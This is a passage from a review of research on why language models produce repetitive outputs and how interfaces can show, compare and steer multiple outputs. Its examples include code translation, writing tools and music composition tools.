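Part of the gap between models and poets probably comes from the size of the collections. As a collection grows, common rhymes keep recurring while new ones become harder to find, so the share of the top 1 per cent tends to rise. Some of the rare words were also mistakes, such as "unrelentless". The main finding holds despite these objections, but it is of little help to someone who asks for three poems, because they are very unlikely to see a rhyme that turns up once in 70,000.

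The two studies differ somewhat on how alike the models are. Matthews and Hamilton found that each model family has its own tendencies. Each Gemma model used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of its poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Switching models may therefore change the vocabulary more than the ideas.

### How post-training narrows the outputs

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, they teach it to give useful answers. This usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference tuning* follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better. A last stage of *reinforcement learning* may reward results that software can check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. Most explanations of mode collapse concern post-training, because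 base models give more varied outputs than finished ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of variety to the people who judge the answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang and colleagues tested for this *typicality bias* in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model assigned to it, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful.

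Suppose the reward for an answer is its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Preference tuning maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. Among equally useful answers, the best solution raises each base probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since γ is greater than 1, likely answers become more likely relative to unlikely ones. If γ is 2, a joke that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. This is the same as halving the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model by its developers.

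The bias is probably real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because much of the variety disappears before preference tuning starts. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers varied in meaning after each training stage, averaged over 15 tasks. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4 per cent in preference tuning. The "Instruct" version lost 38 per cent and then 23 per cent. Think had learned from the answers of just two other models, and Instruct from a broader mix, so Karouzos and colleagues think the training data matters more than the method. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model. But in Zhang and colleagues' own figures for another family of models, the variety score for poems also fell more in supervised fine-tuning, from 45.4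 to 20.8 per cent, than in preference tuning, where it fell to 10.8 per cent.

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it removes mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, so mistakes accounted for most of the loss in the first but much less in the second. In story writing, the finished models beat the base model in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, so users get better stories from a narrower range. The narrowing is easy to miss because wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. In the Think model's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another.

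### Why a higher temperature does little

Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, which should reverse the effect of post-training if post-training acts like a lower temperature. They also used min-p sampling, which is designed to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Extreme repetition became less common, but 61 per cent of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 language models to explain why outputs often vary too little. A model puts most of the probability on a few good tokens and ranks the other good ones far down the list, among thousands of bad ones. Raising the temperature makes all these lower-ranked tokens more likely, and far more of them are bad than good.

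If we add 1,000 nonsense tokens to the three-token example, each with a score of −8, their combined probability is about 3 per cent at *T* = 1 and about 77 per cent at *T* = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text incoherent long before it gives the rarer good options a reasonable probability.

A filter such as top-k would remove the nonsense in this example, because all of it ranks below the good tokens. In real models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found good and bad tokens mixed together far down the ranking, so a cutoff strict enough to exclude the bad tokens also loses good ones. These losses compound with each token. If a filter keeps 90 per cent of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 12 per cent of the good texts.

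As a test, the team used a second model to judge which tokens could lead to acceptable text, and allowed only those for the first two tokens of each answer. The variety score rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter and 0.25 for no filter. Scores varied a lot between requests, but like the poem study, the result suggests that the model contains good alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely finds. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking good tokens above bad ones. Repetition also persists in large models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

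### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In *verbalized sampling*, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, the user or the software asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that a request for one joke favours the most typical joke, while even the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes has to include different ones. The prompt can also ask for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 10 per cent, and lowering this threshold gives more unusual results.

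In one example, the request was for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about an email from a friend, one about the last star going out and one about a disc jockey who collapses mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

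| | One answer per request | A plain list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, but the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the right answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, but only 78 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Designers can reasonably start with a plain list and add probabilities only if their own tests show a benefit.

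Either way, users wait for several answers when they may want one. The basic version of verbalized sampling also lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, and quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once. Designers shouldn't show users the probabilities as a measure of confidence, because the model writes these numbers as part of its text and they don't come from the sampling process.

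Other prompts also help somewhat. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 design problems and 25 prompts, many based on methods human designers use, such as brainstorming. Another prompt asked the model to sort its ideas into categories and then find ideas outside them. Simple strategies made the ideas more original, but they still resembled one another.

### Changing the model

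Developers can also train for variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers from a model match, relative to how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. On questions from three opinion surveys, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level.

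Small amounts of training data could make the match with human variety worse. The one model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. On programming tasks, two of the models began with more variety than human programmers, and training reduced it. Mode collapse is therefore not inevitable. But choosing a survey answer is much simpler than writing a museum label, and few museums have 3,000 good examples. Matching human variety also doesn't improve any single answer.

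*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) needs no data because it alters the model directly. It finds the weights that matter for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and amplifies them. In a study with 720 raters, the altered models' ideas were more original and surprising, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but their suggested uses for everyday objects were less useful. The team could not cleanly separate the weights for creative thinking from those for factual reasoning, so a change that helps one may damage the other.

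Two newer methods aim to let users or software request variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each call up a different mode of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to expose several correct modes on demand, and it preserved variety during later training on maths and code. Such controls could be more useful to designers than temperature, because each setting would produce a different type of answer. However, they require access to training, which most product teams don't have.

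### When variety is a fault

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task. Brainstorming needs variety, and so does representing people, because a model that always falls back on the majority group leaves others out. If factual answers differ in substance, some of them are wrong, and safety rules have to hold however the user words the request. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives an example where narrower output helps, because models more often produce efficient code.

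One answer can call for both variety and consistency. In Dhingra's example, a reply to a question about managing severe chronic pain should offer a range of treatments but never vary the safe dose. Similarly, three drafts of a museum label can tell different stories about a jug, but all must give the same date.

### Temperature sliders and "regenerate" buttons

A temperature slider can't make this distinction because it changes every draw, so a setting that makes the story vary more also makes the date vary more. Labelling the slider "creativity" overstates its effect, since on the evidence above it mostly changes the wording and, at high settings, adds errors. Low settings are still useful for people who want more predictable text.

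A "regenerate" button usually sends the same request again. If the model favours one idea, the next draft will probably repeat it in new words, which helps a user who disliked the wording but not one who disliked the idea. A separate "different idea" button could send the earlier drafts and request something unlike them, or request five angles at once and develop the one the user picks. The software could also vary the request itself. Matthews and Hamilton advise people who want diverse content to avoid open-ended requests, so a label tool could request one draft about the smith and another about the excavation. Adding a second company's model is less reliable, given how similar different models' answers were in Jiang and colleagues' study.

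Before release, designers can check how much a model's outputs vary by running each of a few typical requests 20 or 30 times and counting the distinct ideas. If a request produces only two, a screen with six drafts will mostly repeat them.

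## Showing users several outputs at once

If a model can produce several distinct ideas, the designer must decide how many outputs to generate, how many to show, and how to help users compare, sort, annotate and return to them. An extra output may be the best one, but users need time to judge it.

### One translation or five

In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) measured both sides of this trade-off by asking 32 software engineers at IBM to translate code from Java to Python. Each engineer did two half-hour tasks, one alone and one with translations by TransCoder, an AI model of the time. TransCoder got 30 to 70 per cent of translations right, depending on the languages and the number of attempts. Half the engineers received one AI translation and half received five. Within each group, half the engineers received better translations than the other half.

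An error could be a mistranslated statement, a leftover piece of Java, unnecessary code, or a missing method or comment. Engineers averaged .63 errors per line working alone and .31 with AI help of any kind. The share of methods (self-contained pieces of the program) that worked correctly rose from 31.4 to 50.9 per cent with AI help. These figures leave out the solo attempts of two engineers who gave up early, though both made good progress with the AI.

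Much of the reduction in errors came from the model's output. Its unedited translations had an average error rate of .37, so an engineer who changed nothing would usually have had a lower error rate than one who worked alone. Seventeen of the 32 engineers improved on the translations they received, while nine finished with a higher error rate than any translation they started from.

Having five translations instead of one made no measurable difference to the error rate, but it made the work harder and more annoying:

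| Engineers' ratings, on a 20-point scale | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 4.94 | 9.06 |
| Mental demand | 10.4 | 14.1 |

Nine of the 16 engineers shown five translations said that was too many, while only three of the 16 shown one translation wanted more. The quality of the translations mattered far more than the number. Engineers with the better translations had an error rate of .22, compared with .40 for those with the worse ones.

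Engineers who worked with the better sets had little to gain from the extra versions, because the single translation was already as good as the best of the five. In the worse sets, the single translation was as bad as the worst of the five. For one of the two programs, error rates among the five worse translations ranged from .37 to .60, so choosing well could have removed many errors. Even so, showing five translations brought no overall benefit.

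How the engineers worked helps explain this. Some chose one complete translation and consulted the others when they got stuck. Others worked method by method, copying whichever version looked best, which sometimes left stray code or comments behind. The five versions were in separate files whose tabs hid one another, and one engineer asked for a tool that would show the differences at a click. Many engineers also never ran their code, though doing so would have exposed many of the errors. Measures such as pass@k count a success if any attempt works, but these engineers had to spend much of their half-hour finding out which parts worked.

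With 16 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from five translations. It is good evidence against giving people five long, similar files with no help in comparing them, but it provides much less evidence about five short texts or five files in a better interface.

### Alternatives inside a single output

Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM had already sketched a better interface in *Perfection Not Required?* (2021). They showed 11 IBM engineers a prototype with a single Python translation. At some of the places where the model's confidence was low, a pop-up menu offered other ways to translate the code. Choosing one could also update later lines to match, for example if it changed the name of a variable.

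Two of the engineers found a real mistake in a loop because the menu showed them another way to write it. Several engineers were sceptical when the prototype marked code as uncertain, but began to understand the marks when they saw from the alternatives that the model had been choosing between reasonable options.

The design saves reading because it shows the shared parts only once. Suppose five translations of a 70-line program differ in six lines. Reading all five means reading 350 lines, but one version with menus has 94, made up of 64 shared lines and 30 alternatives. The saving disappears when the outputs have little in common, as with three labels that tell different stories about a jug. The evidence for the design is only suggestive, because the engineers explored the prototype in an interview and Weisz and colleagues did not measure whether it helped the engineers produce better code.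 The 2022 experiment didn't test the menus either.

### Highlighting what many texts share

Another approach is to show every output in full and mark the similarities. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, designing for people who inspect tens to hundreds of outputs, a range they call the *mesoscale*. All eight people they interviewed beforehand, including doctors and start-up founders, read outputs by hand because automatic scores did not predict what would work for them. One founder had printed and read a thousand outputs.

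Their main tool finds sentences that serve the same purpose in different outputs. Each sentence starts in its own group. The software then goes through pairs of sentences, starting with those that share the most words, and merges their groups if the sentences are similar enough and come at a similar point in their texts. At least 70 per cent of the sentences in a merged group must come from different outputs. The interface can show the outputs side by side in a grid, with a colour for each group, or list the sentences by group and grey out words repeated from the line above. A curator comparing ten museum labels could see all the opening sentences together and notice that eight begin with the date.

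Twenty-four graduate students tried this interface and a plain list on two kinds of task. When they chose and edited one of nine drafts of an email, the interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Some liked seeing all nine drafts at once and others found it overwhelming. But when they compared 25 answers from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4, they found significantly more differences with this interface, and most said it made the task easier. They also worked longer with it, 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8, which may account for part of the gain.

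Gero and colleagues suggest that such tools become useful as the number of outputs grows, which is plausible because people can read nine emails without a tool. However, the tasks also differed in kind. Choosing an email to send is optimization, while looking for differences between models is closer to exploration, so the study can't show whether the tools' usefulness depended on the number of outputs or the kind of task.

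In eight case studies, people used the interface on their own work. A participant developing a prompt for feedback on journalism found that it failed once in 50 attempts, often enough to break the web application it was meant for. An academic picked the best version of each sentence in an outline and called this "shopping cart" mode. A participant studying trademark disputes couldn't imagine looking at more than 20 outputs and needed to see each sentence in context.

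The colour highlighting did not help one creative writer, whose stories and poems varied so much that the software found no similar sentences to highlight. The method matches words, so it works best on outputs that are already alike, which seriously limits its use for exploration.

### Arranging outputs by their attributes

Suh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Luminate*, handle varied outputs by planning the variation in advance. Luminate is a writing tool with a text editor on one side and a map of outputs on the other. If a user asks for a story about a rabbit, the software doesn't send that request to the model 30 times. It works in steps:

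1. It asks the model for dimensions on which such stories can differ, such as genre, setting and tone, and for several values of each.
2. It picks one value at random for every dimension, for example a mystery, set in a forest, with a suspenseful tone.
3. It asks the model for a story with those attributes, and does the same for many other combinations in parallel.
4. It shows each story as a dot, which the user can arrange by one or two dimensions, such as genre across the screen and setting up the side.

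Zooming in turns the dots into titles, then keywords, summaries and finally full texts, so users can reject a story without reading it. They can also ask for more stories like one they enjoyed, or for stories that fill a sparse part of the map. Varying the requests in this way should also reduce mode collapse, where the model keeps producing similar stories.

The map can look more complete than it is. Six dimensions of four values each give 4,096 combinations, and 30 stories cover less than 1 per cent of them. The model also chooses the dimensions, so it may leave out the one that matters most to the writer. Writers can add their own dimensions, such as the period when the story is set, and Luminate then revises the existing stories to fit.

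Suh and colleagues tried Luminate with 14 professional writers, all of whom had used ChatGPT. They conclude that it could prevent *fixation*, or settling on an early idea and polishing it without considering others. This claim is suitably cautious for such a small study. It concerns how writers explore ideas and doesn't establish that they write better stories.

### Drawing the outputs as a graph

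Luminate controls how the outputs vary. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead aim to show how a model's outputs vary when the request stays the same. They interviewed 13 researchers who use language models in their work. The researchers often read five to ten outputs to get a sense of what a prompt would produce, but found it hard to tell whether a new prompt had changed the outputs or the differences were due to chance. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

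The team built GROVE, which merges many outputs into one diagram. The software first turns each output into a chain of words. It then merges words from different chains if they match or have similar meanings, but is less likely to merge words that come at very different points in their texts. Words that appear in more outputs are drawn larger. If 20 invented biographies all begin the same way, they share a single path at the start and branch where the names or professions differ.

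If a diagram merges outputs, a reader could follow the start of one biography into the end of another and read a sentence that the model never wrote. GROVE therefore draws each output as its own continuous line through the diagram and keeps the original texts in a list beside it. Selecting a text in the list highlights its line.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three online studies. Participants played the part of game designers who were testing prompts for descriptions of monsters and places, and each person used both views:

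| Task | People compared | More accurate view | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 percentage points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 outputs | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

People did better with the texts themselves in the second and third tasks, where the questions were about details, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had probably produced a sentence. The comparisons exclude the 11 of 47 people in the first study and 18 of 44 in the second who didn't complete both views.

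The graph's advantage in judging variety may be limited to differences in wording. The two sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the researchers counted the higher-temperature set as the more varied one. Temperature mostly changes wording, which is what the graph displays, so people might do no better with it when they need to notice that ten differently worded stories have the same plot. The graph also becomes unreadable for long or very different texts, such as stories about Seattle at a high temperature.

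In all three studies, participants thought the graph gave them a better understanding of the range of outputs, even though they answered two of the three sets of questions more accurately with the list. Designers should therefore be careful about choosing a display based on users' preferences. Combining the graph and the list makes sense, and about 80 per cent of the comments on a combined view were positive, but the studies did not test one.

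Seeing several outputs may also change what people think of the model. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) compared one answer with ten, with and without highlighted similarities. According to Reif and colleagues, the study found that a single answer encourages people to trust the model too much and to think of it as human, while several answers help them see that it works with probabilities. Two drafts with different dates for the same jug would be a useful warning to a curator, even if neither draft was worth keeping.

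### Changing the decisions behind an answer

A user who sees five answers to an open question may not know why they differ. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this by letting users see and change the decisions that lead to each answer. They borrowed the idea from *multiverse analysis* in statistics, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis to find out which choices affect the result.

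One of their examples is "Should we fear death?" A chatbot may reply that fearing death is natural but not useful, which replaces the question with one about usefulness. In the multiverse system, the user first chooses how to approach the question, for example by analysing the concept of fear or by starting from the experience of facing death. Later questions depend on earlier choices, and each path ends in an answer. Users can step back and choose differently, or start from an answer they like and trace the decisions behind it. A similar museum tool might ask whether a label should mention that soldiers looted the jug, and show the labels each choice would produce.

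The system prepares all this in advance. One AI agent writes the decisions and answers, another checks them and a third repairs the faults. The checker looks for vague steps, options that commit the user to something unstated, options that overlap or contradict earlier choices, missing options, and questions that don't follow from the previous ones. The researchers adjusted the system with one expert in each of three fields, and the checks then matched the expert's judgement in 91 per cent of new test cases. Multiverses averaged 140 answers in philosophy, 394 in AI alignment (here, deciding how an assistant should respond to difficult requests) and 632 in poetry.

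Fifteen students took part in the study, five in each field:

- In philosophy, they wrote a short essay after using ChatGPT and revised it after using the multiverse. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one restructured the essay and one added open questions.
- In AI alignment, they ranked four sample responses to a request and described the ideal response, then explored the multiverse. Two changed their ideal response and the other three added reasons, offers of help or points to consider.
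- In poetry, they gathered material for a poem. Four said the multiverse had taught them something about poetry, and none said so of ChatGPT.

Several participants valued seeing where the answers diverged. One found that a single doubtful assumption lay behind a group of bad responses, which is hard to notice in a list. A philosophy student said that getting the same result from ChatGPT would take "probably an order of magnitude of more work".

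The study doesn't test that estimate, because everyone used the multiverse second. People who spend another 20 minutes thinking about an essay will often improve it, whatever tool they use. Ye and colleagues could have checked this by giving some students a second session with ChatGPT. The revisions show that the multiverse gave people something to think about, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

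Overload was a problem here too. One philosophy student worried about "losing the plot", and a poet felt cluttered by so many lines. Two poets doubted that a poem built from the system's ideas would be their own. As Ye and colleagues note, the poets seem to have learned mainly from seeing many finished poems, so a good way to browse poems might have worked just as well for them as the decisions.

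### Saving, sorting and returning to outputs

After comparing outputs, users need to keep some and set the rest aside. Gero and colleagues' participants often wanted to view many outputs first and then only a few. They asked for ways to save the good ones, hide the others and focus on a group with a common theme. Gero and colleagues also suggest letting people annotate outputs and filter them by their notes.

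Luminate has bookmarks and a session history, and it also links each passage that a writer takes from the map to the set of alternatives it came from. A poet who has just added a second stanza can select the first one, reopen its alternatives and swap in a version that fits better. In a chat, the poet would have to scroll back through the conversation to find the right reply.

The IBM engineers who copied code from several translations needed something similar. A tool could record which version each piece came from and point out anything the user had left out, such as a comment. For museum labels, the record would also show which draft had introduced a wrong date, so the curator could check other passages taken from it.

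Letting users save, annotate and revisit outputs seems sensible and takes little effort to add, but the evidence for it is weak. Gero and colleagues proposed saving and annotation after their studies, so they had not tested them. Writers who tried Luminate did use its bookmarks and history, but as part of a much larger system, which makes the effect of those features hard to isolate.

### When several outputs help

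An extra output is worth showing if it is likely to save the user more effort than it takes to judge. Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a translation and 20 minutes to fix the first one. Checking four more would take 40 minutes and save at most 20. A curator who reads a 60-word label in 20 seconds can read four more in under a minute and a half, which is little time to spend for a better opening.

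In optimization, the designer should usually let software do as much of the choosing as possible. If the software can run tests, it can generate many programs and show one that passes. If it can't, a reasonable default is to show one output, with alternatives where the candidates differ. Showing several complete outputs makes sense when they are short or when the choice is a matter of taste.

When users are exploring, showing more outputs can help because users can benefit even from those they reject. A poet in the multiverse study had always found it hard to say what they disliked in poems, but after seeing the same habits in many of them, could point to the use of the second person and the line breaks. A participant in the alignment task found the bad responses as helpful as the good ones. For exploration, the tool should show many outputs, but begin with titles or summaries and arrange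 them by idea, because many full texts shown at once tire these users too.

The same person often switches between the two goals, so a fixed number of outputs won't suit them for long. In the label tool, a button that shows alternatives for the whole label or a single sentence would let the curator switch without the software having to infer the goal.

It is unclear how much of this holds for current models. TransCoder made so many mistakes that finding correct code was a large part of the engineers' task. A current model would probably translate both programs correctly at the first attempt, so five versions would differ mainly in style or design. Comparing them might then be less tiring, or pointless. Luminate also ran on an early model, and the students in Gero and colleagues' study compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Ye and colleagues used much newer models, but they changed the whole interface,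 not just the number of answers. None of these experiments measured whether people produce better work with several outputs from a current model than with one.

The length and type of output also matter. Current models can write whole programs, and users are unlikely to read five of them in full, so they would have to compare test results, summaries or the main design decisions. All of these studies used text or code. A person can judge four pictures at a glance, so the frustration that IBM measured is probably weak evidence about image generators.

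## Controls for steering and revising what the model makes

Showing several outputs helps only if at least one is close to what the user wants. If none is, the user has to reword the request, adjust a control or edit the result. Music is a good field for studying these options, because many people know what effect they want but not how to produce it.

### Why prompts are hard to write

Intent-based outcome specification leaves users to turn a loose goal into a full description, often without knowing what the model will produce from it. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, call the distance between the initial goal and a good prompt the *gulf of envisioning*. They divide it into three gaps:

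- The *capability gap* is not knowing what the model can do, and so what task to set it.
- The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request.
- The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect from the output.

Their example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". A better prompt would say that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and ask for a toast of about five minutes with some humour and a reference to golf. The user knows all this but may not realise they need to include it. A curator who has never seen a good museum label for children has a different problem, because rewording the prompt won't help until they have some idea of what to ask for.

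The paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't show how often each of its three gaps makes a prompt fail. But a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, found that people consistently leave out instructions and detail, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Trial and error is only a partial remedy. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that correcting an output round by round can become guesswork, and that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see.

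People also lack the vocabulary for some requests. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 194 people to describe a musical idea to an AI system. Sixty-one told only a story, such as "A whale falls and all things flourish", while 13 gave only musical instructions. Music is harder to request than a picture of a smiling woman, which a user can describe by saying what it should show. For example, nobody can point to the passage of the *Moonlight Sonata* that represents moonlight.

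### Three kinds of control

Sliders, menus and buttons let users express some of their wishes without a prompt. The IBM principles recommend generic controls as well as controls that suit the technology and the use. Bougueng Tchemeube, Ens and Pasquier (2025), in *Calliope*, describe a web tool for composers that has all three kinds:

| Kind of control | General examples | Examples in Calliope |
|---|---|---|
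| Generic | Number of outputs, random seed | Number of versions to generate at once |
| Specific to the technology | Movement through an image model's internal space | Number of bars the model processes at each step |
| Specific to the domain | Reading level of a text, solubility of a molecule | Instrument, number of notes per bar |

Some models represent each image or melody as a point in an "internal space", where nearby points produce similar results. If a user moves in small steps from the point for one face to the point for another, the model produces a series of faces in between. *AI Song Contest* (Huang, Koops and colleagues, 2020) describes how the band Yacht used such a model to find melodies "in between" lines from its own earlier songs.

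Controls that expose a model's technical settings are often hard for users to understand. *A Deep User Interface for Exploring LLaMa* (Perumal and Panda, 2025) describes an interface with a dial for top-p and a graph for two settings that discourage repetition. The frequency penalty, α, has more effect each time a word recurs, while the presence penalty, β, applies in full once a word has appeared. The software divides the word's probability by (1 + α × the number of earlier uses) × (1 + β). If both penalties are 0.5, the probability of a word that has already appeared three times is divided by 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75.

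Ten postgraduate students with backgrounds in computing and data science tried the interface. They gave its layout about 4.6 out of 5 but wanted a clearer explanation of what the settings did, so Perumal and Panda added written descriptions. The study had no comparison interface and provides little evidence about whether the controls helped people get the text they wanted. But if these students needed an explanation, a curator probably will too.

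Domain-specific controls are closer to what users care about, but designers have to build them for each field and check that they work. For example, a reading-level menu that only adds "for children" to the prompt may not make the text easier to read. A label tool could also measure the reading level of each draft and discard those that miss the target.

### Splitting a task into visible steps

In *AI Chains*, software splits a task into several prompts and feeds each result into the next. Users can see and edit each one. A label tool could first list the facts in the catalogue record, then propose an angle, then write the draft. If the list contained a wrong date, the curator could correct it before it reached the label.

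Songwriters have independently arrived at a similar way of working. Huang and colleagues surveyed 13 teams (61 people) that entered a 2020 contest for songs made with AI. A few teams first tried to generate a whole song at once, but they couldn't control the result or reach professional quality. Most used separate models for parts such as lyrics, melody and drums. One team generated a rhythm first, then used a second model to choose a pitch for each note. Working in stages let teams refine each part before passing it on.

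The team that separated rhythm from pitch generated more than 450 melodies and bass lines, and used software to pick out the catchy ones before giving them to an artist. Several teams found generating and sorting so much material painstaking. The parts also had to fit together, and most teams matched lyrics to melodies by hand.

The survey had no comparison group, and today's music services can produce complete songs. But better quality has not solved the problem of control. *MusiChat* (Liao, Liao and Zhang, 2026) finds that most music systems still make users recreate a piece to change it.

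### Steering tools for novice composers

Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, began by watching 11 novices use a model that completes short pieces for four voices. The novices had played an instrument but had little or no composing experience. Many found that the model added too much at once, so they could hear that something was wrong but not which note caused it. They also couldn't tell the model what mood they wanted. One wrote a dark, suspenseful opening and got back something suited to "an upscale restaurant".

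The team then built Cococo, a music editor with four tools for steering the same model:

- *Voice lanes* let the user choose which voices the model should write, and for which part of the piece. A user can ask for just a bass line under a melody.
- An *example-based slider* makes the new notes more or less like a passage the user has selected.
- Two *semantic sliders* run from happy to sad and from conventional to surprising. The second is a temperature control under another name.
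- *Multiple alternatives* shows three versions by default, along with the original, and plays each one in the context of the whole piece.

The example slider and the happy–sad slider change the model's probability for each note. The software multiplies that probability by a second number, the *soft prior*, which is higher for the notes the slider favours. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

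Suppose the model gives C a probability of 60 per cent, E 30 per cent and F 10 per cent, and the user wants something similar to a passage with an E at that point. If the soft prior is 0.6 for E and 0.2 for the others, the products are 0.12 for C, 0.18 for E and 0.02 for F. After rescaling, E has a probability of 56 per cent, C 38 per cent and F 6 per cent. The slider makes E the most likely note, but the model can still produce another note that fits the surrounding music better. The team could add this to an existing model without retraining it.

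Twenty-one novices each composed two short pieces to match a picture, one with Cococo and one with a conventional interface. The conventional interface also let them erase any passage and have the model fill it in again. They rated both systems from 1 to 7:

| | Cococo | Conventional interface |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Comprehensible | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Able to express creative goals | 5.5 | 3.8 |
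| Effort | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The difference in effort was not statistically significant. Participants described the effort of learning and using the controls in Cococo, and the effort of getting the music they wanted without those controls in the other interface.

Many people built their pieces one voice at a time. Because they had heard each voice on its own, they could later tell which one was causing a problem. The sliders also helped them learn what the model could do. One person moved the example slider to "similar", got four identical results, and gradually moved it back to see what changed.

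The slider labels were less reliable. Cococo had no control for speed, so some people moved the slider towards "conventional" to get slow music and towards "surprising" to get shorter notes. This worked only sometimes, because the slider changed how predictable the notes were and affected their length only indirectly.

The ratings are good evidence that novices felt more in control with Cococo. They can't show which of the four tools was responsible, because everyone who used Cococo had all of them. No outside listeners judged whether the music was better.

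### A better interface or a better model

In *Expressive Communication*, Louie, Engel and Huang (2021) added those listeners and tested the effect of a better model. They asked 26 people from various professions to compose 15-second piano pieces that expressed the picture and keywords on a card. Each person made four pieces, two to compare interfaces and two to compare models, and had ten minutes for each piece.

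In the simpler interface, the user requested ten random pieces and chose one. The steering interface divided the piece into three five-second chunks. The user chose an opening from ten options, then a middle and an ending from five options each, each continuing the music already chosen. Menus let the user ask for changes such as slower, higher or more dissonant music. These menus filtered music that the model had already generated, whereas Cococo's sliders changed the probabilities. The model had generated 100 openings, 100 middles for each opening and 100 endings for each middle, which made a million possible pieces.

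For the comparison of models, composers used the radio interface with PerformanceRNN and with Music Transformer, a larger model that is better at developing a theme. Twenty listeners then compared the two pieces in each pair, which gave 1,020 ratings on a scale from −2 to 2. A positive number means that they preferred the steering interface or the better model:

| | Increase in composers' rating of control | Increase in composers' rating of ownership | Listeners' preference for how well the piece evoked the card |
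|---|---|---|---|
| Steering interface instead of radio | 2.42 | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| Better model instead of weaker one | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The better interface increased composers' sense of control more than seven times as much as the better model did, but the two had similar effects on listeners. Someone who builds a piece from three chunks will feel more responsible for it than someone who picks one of ten, even if the results sound much alike. Neither the better interface nor the better model made a significant difference to how well composers thought their pieces expressed the card.

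Listeners also thought that both improvements made the music sound more musical. The preference for the better model was 0.38. The size of the steering interface's effect is unclear because the paper reports a negative average that contradicts its description of the result. The paper also reports identical averages in both comparisons for composers' ability to find several solutions, so its claim that the interface helped more with this is in doubt.

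Louie and colleagues tested the steering interface only with the better model, and compared the models only through the radio interface. They therefore can't say whether steering makes up for a weak model or matters less as models improve. The radio interface also gives composers little control whichever model it uses, which probably reduced the model's effect on those ratings.

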